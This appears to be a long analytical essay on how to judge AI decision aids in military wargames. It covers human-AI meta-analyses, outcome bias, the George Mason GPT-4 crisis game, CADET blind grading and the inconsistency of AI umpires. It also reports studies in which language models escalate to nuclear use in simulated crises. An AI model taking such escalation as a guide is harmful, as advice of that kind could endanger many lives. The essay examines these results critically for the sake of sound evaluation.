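*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = –0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

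Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 percent right alone and 90 percent with the AI, so an AI that is less accurate than people can still help them. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

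Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = –0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone, so the rest could not show whether the people were adding anything.

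Both analyses slightly underrate the combination because they compare it with whichever side happened to score higher, the same problem as with the best of six tools in DASH-3. The results also vary widely between experiments. Planning may differ from most of the tasks in the 2024 analysis, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In the few tasks where people created something, the combination did a little better than either side alone, though this could be chance. Still, if an AI really is much better than a crew, the crew using it will most likely score somewhere between the crew alone and the AI alone.

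Practice might narrow the gap. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked design features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave feedback showed somewhat better results for humans and AI working together, though the authors call the finding tentative.

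In war, feedback comes late and is hard to trace to one piece of advice. For *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. After a bad result, the players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The players had advice in every game, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

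### The comparison an exercise needs

To support a claim about a decision aid, an exercise must compare people who have the aid with similar people who don't, on the same kind of problems, and the aid should be assigned at random. Neither the software's score when it runs alone nor a test in which users must follow its advice can replace this comparison. When the US defense research agency DARPA tested an aid called RAID, commanders had to follow its advice, so the test reveals little about what they would do if they were free to refuse.

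Testing the AI alone as part of such an exercise can take little extra work. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how, using a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial covered nearly 1,900 cases. A judge saw a computer's recommendation in a random selection of them, but the researchers had the recommendation for every case. The judge agreed with the computer in about 76 percent of cases with the advice and 70 percent without it, but made no fewer mistakes with it. The computer alone tended to do worse than the judge. Without that comparison, the rise in agreement might have been mistaken for a sign that the advice was working.

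Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the computer's performance only within a range, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different ruling. Wargamers can compare decisions more easily because they can run the rejected plan through the same simulation as the chosen one. In a game of many turns, this works only for the first decision, because later decisions depend on earlier ones. To test the AI beyond that point, wargamers would have to let it play its own game from the start.

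The organizers should also record each piece of advice, whether it was right, and what the users would have done without it. If users get 60 answers right on their own and 70 with an aid that gets 80 alone, the aid is worth having. The record would show whether they fell ten short of the aid's score because they refused good advice or because they gave up their own right answers to follow bad advice.

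## What counts as a better decision

To record whether an aid's advice was right, the organizers of an exercise must choose among four measures, which can rank the same plans in different orders. Speed is how quickly a planner produces a plan. Feasibility is whether the forces could carry it out. Outcome is what happens in the game when they try. Decision quality is whether the plan was the best choice given what the planner knew at the time.

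The four give different results in a variation on the airbase example. The commander wants as many of the three fighters as possible ready to fly after 150 minutes. As before, Plan A sends all three to North and has two ready by then, while Plan B sends one to South and has all three ready unless a missile hits. A new Plan C sends all three to South, where the single ground crew can ready only one in time. According to the latest intelligence, there is a 20 percent chance that Red will fire. If it does, the missile has an even chance of a kill, so Plan B carries a 10 percent risk of losing an aircraft. The commander has said that having the third fighter ready is worth up to a 25 percent risk of such a loss.

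Software that proposed Plan C within a second would win on speed. All three plans are feasible, because the fighters have fuel for 50 minutes and South is 40 minutes away, so feasibility doesn't distinguish between them. Plan B is the best decision, since its risk is well under the commander's limit. If Red fires and hits, Blue has two fighters ready and has lost the third. Plan A would have given it the same two, with the third ready 50 minutes later, so the better decision has led to the worse outcome. This will happen about one time in ten, and the commander would still be right to choose Plan B again on the same information.

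The measures also affect each other. If the fighters circle while the planners think, South is out of reach after ten minutes. A crew that needs 19 minutes, as crews typically did at DASH-3, would have to settle for Plan A however good its judgment was. In a case like this, a fast tool does lead to better decisions, but only because the slow planner has fewer options left.

Speed, feasibility and outcome are fairly easy to measure with a stopwatch, a checklist and a finished game, respectively. Measuring decision quality requires knowing the odds and the commander's priorities, which the example stipulates but a real exercise may never record. It is therefore tempting to use one of the other measures in its place. DASH-3's 97 percent figure, for instance, counts viable plans, and Plan C would presumably have been among them.

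### Outcome bias

Outcome is the most tempting substitute for the quality of a decision, because people judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from –3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and –0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

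Psychologists call this outcome bias. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician had missed something, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from –30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and –6.5 when he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). A plan can therefore look wise merely because the alternative turned out badly, which is a risk for any exercise that plays out a human plan and a machine plan side by side.

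Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 times the spread of individual ratings, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The difference in design probably explains much of the increase. The students in 1988 read both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, while each participant in 2023 read only one. People who hear about a wargame are like the 2023 participants, since they usually learn of only one ending.

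Outcomes can still be fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew has some reason to suspect that a bad decision led to a disaster. This matters little in a wargame, because the white cell wrote the briefings and can look up what each side knew. The outcomes of a long series of similar decisions also teach the judge about the odds, but most wargames are played only once.

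### China backs down once and attacks once

In December 2023 George Mason University ran a game in which humans got a better outcome than OpenAI's GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two versions of the committee of deputies that prepares decisions for the US National Security Council. One consisted of nine people, many of them former officials. In the other, GPT-4 played all nine roles and wrote the joint recommendation. Both faced the same crisis, set in 2026, in which an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships surround it. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns of about 40 minutes.

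The human council was more confrontational from the start. It authorized limited lethal force to reach the destroyer, while the AI council told the fleet to act defensively and keep channels open. When China blocked trade routes, the humans threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait and ordered a covert cyber operation against Chinese jamming. The AI council chose narrow sanctions, cyber defense and diplomacy. In the last turn, Chinese troops massed near Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan holds close to the mainland. The humans imposed sweeping sanctions and ordered the escorts to begin, and China backed down. When China faced the AI council, it seized the islands and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan itself.

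The debriefs suggest this happened because the China team thought the human council was more willing to use force. Jaffer and Jones conclude that the council's early show of resolve shaped the team's decisions. This is a plausible explanation for these two plays, but it does not establish that the humans decided better.

The human council privately concluded that the islands were indefensible and decided not to use force to protect them, yet China spared them. The AI council recommended preparing for a rapid response there, but the China team had already formed its view by then and took the islands. The humans may have bluffed skillfully, and they may also have been lucky that the China team did not call the bluff.

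A made-up example shows why playing each option once cannot settle which is better. Suppose confrontation makes China back down seven times out of ten and starts a war the other three, while caution always loses the islands. If a war would be twice as bad as losing the islands, the expected harm from confrontation is 0.6 times the harm of losing them, so confrontation is better. If a war would be ten times as bad, the expected harm is three times that of losing the islands, so caution is better. In both cases, a single play of confrontation will most likely end with China backing down, so the spectators would see the same good outcome whether the decision was sound or reckless.

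The councils also had no agreed way to weigh different results against each other. The organizers asked players to rank seven goals, which included protecting Taiwan, preventing a wider conflict and protecting American service members. The AI council ranked protecting service members first throughout, while the humans ranked it lower once the destroyer was safe. Jaffer and Jones see this as a sign that the humans thought more strategically. They may be right, but a president who cared most about avoiding American deaths might have preferred the AI's ranking.

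The two councils did not face quite the same opponent either. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the China team was not fully separated from the human council and was present for some of its conversations. The players were Americans, who may have assumed that China would react as they would. GPT-4 left parts of its questionnaires blank, and the organizers chose not to ask again. Jaffer and Jones say that the game lacked a robust control and offers only limited conjecture.

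Another finding from the same game depends less on its outcome. GPT-4's long lists included plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the humans had considered. In the debriefs, the humans said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if an assistant had suggested them. This is modest evidence that GPT-4 could have been a useful adviser, even though it got the worse result as a decision maker.

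### Crisis games without a right answer

Researchers who compare language models with human experts in such crises usually avoid declaring a winner. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a game from the Stanford group that also supplied the original George Mason scenario, and they designed it to have "no best action choice". The game was played by 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia, in 48 teams. Over two moves, each team chose from 21 possible actions in a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Three OpenAI models, all since superseded, played the same game 80 times each.

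A model can agree with experts on most actions and still differ from them on the most important ones. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But it was also more inclined than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let a new AI weapon act fully automatically. Counting matching actions would rank GPT-3.5 as the best adviser, but that count gives opening fire the same weight as raising defense production.

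Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate a team of humans accurately, not to say what the United States ought to do, which limits what the comparison can show about advice. Under those instructions, a departure from the experts was a failure at the assigned task. The models had clear faults by that standard. Their simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, and describing a whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did.

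Later work has found that models also differ greatly from one another. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) described 640 possible military interventions to GPT-4o mini and asked it to score each from 0 to 100 on whether to invade. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while heavy civilian or military casualties lowered it by much less. Chupilkin then tested other models, and their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A claim that "AI" is more or less warlike than people therefore depends heavily on which model is tested. The experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether 2.1 or 39.1 is the better average.

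The best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ordered from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side passed the point that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Some options above that point are threats against cities rather than strikes, so the figure may overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those games a random accident in the simulation had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

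Payne calls these rates remarkably high by historical standards. But the rules favored escalation. After each turn, the software shifted territory toward the side that had chosen the more escalatory option, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted in full only once somebody had crossed the nuclear threshold. Some briefings also encouraged escalation. Players read in one that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that backing down would set off a cascade of defections among allies.

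Judging decisions in these games by outcome gives odd results. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents this shift as one of the study's most policy-relevant findings, since a model that looks cautious in one test may be aggressive in another. That is a good reason to test models in more than one setting, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 decided badly in either. If a game awards everything to the side with more territory, a player who is behind on the last turn and holds back is certain to lose. Whether escalating is then a good decision depends on whether the player should care about winning the game or about what a nuclear strike would mean if the game were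 real.

Payne responds to the charge that the setting dictated the results by noting that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. In the scenario about allied credibility, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. So the rules cannot be the whole explanation. They could still account for much of the overall level of escalation, but we can't tell how much without human teams playing the same roles.

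In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which the use of nuclear weapons seemed to depend on whether one side, Red, had an explicit objective. The AI players were two nuclear powers with a border dispute. At first they set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

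League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, may cause escalation. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts full of coercive strategy. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot decide between the two explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. A larger experiment could separate these factors by having the same models and human teams play all four versions, with and without an objective and with and without a menu. If people with Red's objective also turned to nuclear weapons, the game would be the more likely cause.

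### Is it a defect to differ from experts?

When a model stands in for particular people in a wargame, the better decision is clearly the one those people would be most likely to make. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional wargames exist to model human decisions, and that people bring grudges, forgetfulness and an interest in survival that a language model lacks. If a model plays Chinese leaders in the red cell, every difference between it and those leaders makes the game less informative, even if its moves are cleverer than theirs would be.

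An adviser, by contrast, would be useless if its advice always matched what the staff already thought. An aid can be better than experts only if it sometimes differs from them. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, takes this more hopeful view of the nuclear simulations, arguing that such models will mainly help people think differently about escalation and risk.

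There is still good reason to treat an adviser's departures from experts as a warning. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists what leaders must often do in crisis bargaining: see the situation as the opponent does, grasp costs that are not material, and slow events down so that tempers can cool. Experts may do these things without being able to explain them. A model could then argue fluently for a strike but omit the consideration that would have stopped an experienced official. This matters in practice because such models already advise human strategists, as Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

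The strength of this argument depends on how good the experts are. In fields where they get quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, their agreement is strong evidence. Nobody has had that kind of practice in nuclear crises between great powers. Experts in a wargame may also behave unlike leaders in a real crisis. League and Dawson note that games bias players toward action. Players also know that a simulated nuclear strike kills no one.

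One way around that problem is to compare the models with history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a crisis over Greenland, compares the models' moves with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Those leaders faced real consequences, but what they did may not have been the best they could do. Payne points out that the historical record may also be misleading because no great-power crisis has yet led to nuclear use, either because leaders' restraint is robust or because the world has been lucky.

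On balance, evaluators should examine an adviser's reasoning when its advice differs from that of experts, but the difference alone is a poor reason to mark it down. The difference becomes a defect when someone can identify the mistake behind it, such as a plan to hold an island with forces that cannot get there in time. Some mistakes can be detected even when no one knows the right answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) observes that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether models show more restraint in other languages. If a model given the same facts recommended a strike when asked in English but negotiations when asked in Japanese, evaluators could tell without a panel of experts that something other than the facts was influencing the advice.

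### Where an agreed standard exists

Questions about fuel, range and timing have right answers. Anyone with the performance figures can work out whether the fighters can reach South, when they will be ready, whether a missile has the range to hit them and whether two aircraft need the same ground crew at once. An exercise can therefore score an aid against people on these questions without relying on anyone's taste. The comparison is useful to a planning staff because mistakes in arithmetic can ruin an otherwise good plan.

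The standard is only as good as the figures it uses. For instance, a checker that ignores weather would accept the infrared weapon chosen under a cloudy sky in the DASH-2 example.

No comparable standard exists for deciding whether to escort merchant ships through a blockade, whether an opponent is bluffing or how many aircraft an airfield is worth. The answers depend on how the enemy will react and what the commander values. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) accordingly describes itself as an evaluation of models' "tendencies" in escalation and arms control, whereas a mathematics benchmark would count correct answers.

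Most courses of action raise both kinds of question. The human council at George Mason judged that Kinmen and Matsu could not be defended. This was largely a claim about distances, forces and time, which a military analyst could check. The council also had to decide how much of that judgment to reveal to China, which was the other kind of question, and the good outcome may have depended on that decision.

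Organizers can narrow the dispute by having the commander state the trade-offs before play begins. In the airbase example, the 25 percent limit makes Plan B the right choice for anyone who accepts the odds. Planners who still prefer Plan A must be disputing the 20 percent chance that Red will fire. If they think the chance is really 60 percent, Plan B's risk rises to 30 percent, above the limit, and they are right to keep all three fighters at North.

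## Who decides which side did better

In a wargame, the umpires of the white cell rule on events such as whether a missile hit, so that play can continue. When nobody plays the plans out, graders judge them on paper. Any report that an AI outscored people therefore depends on the judgment of these third parties, whom press accounts rarely describe.

### Rules, judgment and mixtures

Umpires in the first Prussian wargames used tables and dice to determine results, such as the damage a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgment instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. Both methods are still used. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study of AI umpires, takes the current terms from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpires decide from professional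 experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the lead umpire may change the result given by the rules.

Suppose Red's missile is on its way to South. A rigid umpire reads a hit chance of 50 percent from a table and rolls a die. A free umpire might declare a miss, reasoning that Red's crews have had little practice. A semi-rigid umpire rolls the die and gets a hit, but may overrule it because Blue has just towed the fighter into a concrete shelter, which the table doesn't account for.

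Rigid rules treat both sides alike only when the rules cover the moves both sides make. If Blue lands aircraft on a highway and the rules table has no entry for that, the planner who thought of it gains nothing. A free umpire can reward the idea, but another umpire might rule differently on the same move. Some games combine the two by letting an umpire overrule the rules. If the white cell logs both the rule's result and the final ruling, a reader comparing an AI with people can count how often the umpire intervened and which side benefited.

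Fixed rules also contain judgments, which the rule writers made before the game. Somebody set the hit chance at 50 percent and left out the shelters. When a simulator applies the rules automatically, the players seldom see those decisions.

Some questions are hard to put into rules. In *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, Turnitsa (2016) favored combining tabletop play with digital calculation, but thought no game system could assess whether a commander had correctly worked out what the enemy wanted and what would stop it, so human umpires would have to interpret that. Today's language models readily produce answers to such questions, which makes it more important to find out how good those answers are.

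### Umpires as the dominant players

Free judgment works best when the umpire has seen many similar cases. No umpire has that experience with new problems, and Downes-Martin argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that this makes the results unreliable. He sets out the steps of this argument most clearly in an earlier conference paper, *Adjudication* (2011).

In tactical combat, umpires can use physics and the record of past engagements to work out what could happen, then roll a die to pick one of the possibilities. They have no such record for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because nobody has fought one. They must decide what could happen, what does happen, and how much to tell each side, though they know little more about such wars than the players. Downes-Martin asks why, if the umpires' expert advisers do know more, those experts are not playing. The players can react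 only to the world the umpires describe, so the umpires' guesses drive the game. This makes the umpires its dominant players, although everyone treats them as impartial controllers.

Downes-Martin adds that the umpires are unlikely to notice. They tend to be senior people, and he cites research finding that experienced people overrate their control over events and that unskilled people overrate their skill. The second finding applies even to senior umpires when the game is about a new kind of war, because everyone is unskilled at that.

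A Cold War game shows how much an umpire's handling of one move can matter. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied the archives of such games. American officials who played in them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency but never got the chance to give the order. An audience member suggested that the game's mechanics may have produced the strike, and that the control team should have asked whether the players still wanted it. Anyone counting nuclear strikes would have attributed this one to the players.

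Not all wargamers think rulings matter so much. At the same forum, Pete Pellegrino said that anyone focused on the output of adjudication "rather than player decisions" was watching the wrong thing. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, most wargames don't need more precise rulings, and AI and models would add false precision. If the purpose of a game is to hear how officers reason about a blockade, a debatable ruling does little harm, since it gives them something to reason about. The objection is much weaker when the purpose is to find out which side did better, because the score then consists of rulings.

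An umpire can dominate a game without favoring either side. If the umpires of the airbase game believe that Red always fires, they will apply that belief whether a person or a machine wrote the plan, so dominance alone doesn't make a comparison unfair. But a belief applied equally may still suit one side's habits. In the George Mason crisis game, the people playing China thought the human council was more willing to use force, and backed down. A China team with a different view of resolve might have rewarded GPT-4's caution, and neither team could have checked its view against a known answer.

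Downes-Martin proposes two remedies. One is to treat the umpires as players and analyze their decisions along with everyone else's. The other is to study the beliefs behind the moves. He reasons that beliefs change slowly and so may carry over to real life, whereas people are poor at predicting what they would decide in other circumstances, but he calls this a hypothesis. A 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College used the second remedy, comparing the messages players meant to send with those their opponents received. It did not analyze the umpires, so it offers no evidence about the first remedy, which matters more for a trial of AI.

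### Midway and Millennium Challenge

In two famous cases, senior officers reversed rulings made during a game. In May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in tabletop games aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In one game, American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a game about later operations. A month later, in the actual battle, the US Navy sank both ships and two other carriers.

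Okumiya, the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, told this story in a postwar book he wrote with another officer, Mitsuo Fuchida. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully found Fuchida unreliable about important parts of the battle, which is a reason for caution here too. Ugaki's ruling may also have been more realistic, since in the real battle the land-based bombers hit none of the carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers sank them.

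Even if Ugaki was right about bombers, he was a poor choice of umpire because he was chief of staff of the fleet whose plan the game was supposed to test. His ruling removed a warning about that plan, and the other officers could not tell whether he ruled that way because bombers usually miss or because he wanted the operation to go ahead.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was much larger. It cost US Joint Forces Command about $250 million and combined simulations with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red cell. He struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation. The white cell restored the fleet and then restricted what Red could do, for example by forbidding it to shoot down the aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper quit as Red's commander and complained that the exercise was rigged and that Joint Forces Command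 would use it to endorse concepts nobody had properly tested.

The command's leaders denied that the exercise was rigged. They had thousands of real troops waiting to practice landings and could not send them home just because a simulated fleet had been sunk. That is a good reason to restart a training event, but Blue's later success is then weak evidence of how its concepts would fare against a free opponent. The command's report later acknowledged that the limits on Red had led to a scripted ending. Both sides of the dispute can be largely right, because the exercise was meant both to train troops and to test concepts.

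In both cases the reversal became public because someone with a grievance wrote about it. If the software's plan fails on the first ruling and succeeds on the second, there could be no record of the change unless the white cell writes down both rulings.

### How bias could enter a trial of AI

An umpire who knows which plan came from the machine and has an opinion of software can bias the comparison without cheating. Format can have a similar effect even when the umpire doesn't know who wrote each plan. Software produces complete tables with consistent abbreviations, while a crew under time pressure produces crossed-out notes, and a grader may take neatness as a sign of careful thought. Neatness has some real value, since subordinates have to read the plan, but it should not affect the score in an exercise meant to measure tactical judgment.

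Umpires also fill gaps in the plans they judge, which can bias the result. A crew might write "recover at North and South as fuel allows" without saying which aircraft refuels first. An umpire who used to fly may assume that the crew would start with the emptiest, as any pilot would. If the software leaves out the same detail, the umpire may read its plan literally and let an aircraft run out of fuel. The umpire could also favor the software by trusting that it worked out the detail somewhere. According to Epstein, Weuve and colleagues use the term "hand wave" for cases where events break a game's rules because the umpires don't keep track of their own assumptions. Their remedy is to write down the main assumptions behind each ruling.

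It also matters who pays the umpires. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, describes three groups of powerful people who may interfere with a game: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. In one case, he watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative force changes on a major wargame halfway through, over the director's objections. The analysts could then no longer compare events before and after the changes. In another, a retired three-star officer redesigned a game while playing in it. He also writes that some sponsors arrive with an answer they want the game to support.

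These are one person's recollections, without names or dates, so they show that such things happen but not how often. Something similar could happen in a trial of AI. The human crews might play in bad weather, and the program's manager might then ask the white cell to leave out the weather when the AI tools are tested, because the tools cannot process it yet. The request would sound reasonable, but granting it would make the comparison unfair.

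Downes-Martin recommends that game directors have no career stake in the result and that sponsors not control the funding. If superiors insist on a change during play, he says, the director should record in the final report who asked for it and how it probably affected the results. He also advises directors to ask sponsors early why they want the game. A sponsor deciding whether to buy a tool needs a different exercise from a sponsor who has already bought it.

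Outsiders are unlikely to notice flaws that the director misses. Rubel (2006) warned that worthless games can look successful to unsuspecting sponsors, and that people have little incentive to criticize a game in which others have invested heavily.

### The CADET experiment

Some of these problems disappear if the judges never learn who wrote the plans. The US Army tried this more than 20 years ago with CADET, the part of the ICCES planning tool that expanded an officer's sketch into a schedule of up to 500 actions. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET's developers compared it with human staffs.

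The CADET experiment used five scenarios from past US Army exercises, each an attack by a brigade, and the schedules that staffs had written by hand at the time. For each scenario, CADET produced its own schedule from the same sketch. A retired officer reviewed its output and changed or deleted at most 2 to 3 percent of the entries. This gave ten plans, five by people and five by CADET with light human editing.

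The developers then made two versions of every schedule, one that looked human and one that looked machine-made, without changing the content. They typed up the human schedules in their original style and made copies with standard abbreviations and correct spelling. They kept CADET's schedules in their original style and made copies with added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms.

Nine judges each received four of the 20 packages at random. All were active or recently retired Army and Marine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels. No judge saw two packages from the same scenario, and nobody told them how the plans were made. They gave each plan two grades from 1 to 10, one for correctness and feasibility and one for completeness. They also rated it against typical Army work, which the instructions equated with a grade of 5.

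Human plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues also give the averages for the undisguised versions, so the averages for the disguised versions can be calculated approximately.

| Author of the plan | Human-looking version | Machine-looking version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET, lightly edited | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

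The judges showed no prejudice against plans that looked computerized and, if anything, preferred them. The tidy version raised the average grade by about 1.1 points for human plans and 0.4 for CADET's, a larger effect than whether a human or CADET wrote the plan. With so few grades this could easily be chance, but it is a good reason not to let one side hand in neater work. Comparing the plans as they originally looked would have put CADET half a point ahead, while comparing them in disguise puts it slightly behind.

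Even with the style disguised, CADET's schedules were longer and more detailed, and some judges strongly disliked this. Their comments suggest they thought human staff officers had wasted time on excessive detail. So these judges apparently did not realize the schedules were CADET's, but the length still affected the grades they gave.

CADET ran in less than two minutes and the review took about 20 minutes, for a total of about 0.4 person-hours per plan. Nobody recorded how long the staffs took, but people familiar with similar exercises estimated about 16 person-hours. That is a 40-fold reduction, somewhat less than the "almost two orders of magnitude" that the paper reports. The comparison also leaves out the time spent entering the sketch into the computer. But even if the staffs needed only half the estimated time and entering the sketch added 20 minutes, CADET would still have saved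 about nine-tenths of the labor.

### What "no significant difference" shows

Kott and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the human and machine grades, and concluded that CADET saved time "without loss of quality". But the lack of a significant difference does not establish that no quality was lost. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. In a small experiment with widely scattered grades, chance alone can produce large differences, so the experiment will often miss a real one.

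Nine judges each graded four packages, giving 36 assessments. If half were of CADET's plans and half of human plans, and all were independent with a standard deviation of 2, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in average grade runs from about 1.5 points worse for CADET to about 1.1 points better. This interval is rough, because there were only ten different plans and each judge's grades may be correlated. The data are compatible with a modest gain, no difference, or a loss of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, which would matter to most commanders.

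To show that two kinds of plan are equally good, the organizers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept, then run an experiment large enough to rule out a bigger one. Suppose the limit is half a point, the plans really are equal, and the grades vary as much as they did for CADET. The experiment would then need about 270 assessments of each kind of plan to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger difference, whereas CADET had about 18.

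The judges would almost certainly have noticed if CADET's plans had been three points worse, so the experiment does rule out a severe failure. That may be enough to justify a larger trial of a tool that cuts 16 hours of work to less than one. Kott and colleagues also published the grades, their spread and how they disguised the plans, which is more than most later exercises offer.

### AI as umpire and judge

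Each of two companies generated more than 6,000 plans at DASH-2, too many for a panel of officers to read. Language models could read them all, and some organizations already use such models as umpires. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that a few seminars at the college tried language models in the academic year 2026 to speed up adjudication, after games with strict rules had given mixed results.

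An earlier project found that adjudication was perhaps the hardest job to give a language model. The system in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) runs crises in which players can try anything, and its creators considered hallucination the key to making such games work, because the model has to invent what happens next. Invention is useful for telling a story, but in a contest between two planners, an invented fog bank over South could decide the winner.

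Epstein measured how much an AI umpire's rulings vary. The test used 378 player actions from nine games of one exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The players followed a script, so a ruling could not change what they did next. For each action, the player stated its odds of success and listed arguments for and against. The umpire then set a target number, sometimes with a bonus or penalty, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

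In one example, a player claims a 60 percent chance of success and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds a bonus of 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses the target and bonus instead, it sets a target of 12 with no bonus, and the same action fails.

Epstein also ran each AI umpire again on the same actions. When the models could only adjust the rulebook's target, a second run changed 2.9 percent of the results for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 6.1 percent for Gemini. When the models set the target themselves, those figures rose to 15.9 percent for Opus 5 and 13.5 percent for Gemini. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that. So when the models set the target themselves, much of the apparent difference between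 AI umpires may come from a single umpire's inconsistency between runs.

If an AI and a human crew each submitted 20 plans to an umpire that changes 15 percent of its rulings when it judges the same plans again, about three results on each side would change in a second run. Some of these changes would cancel out, but the gap between the two sides would still shift by about two plans on average, so a 14 to 12 win would be very weak evidence that the winner's plans were better.

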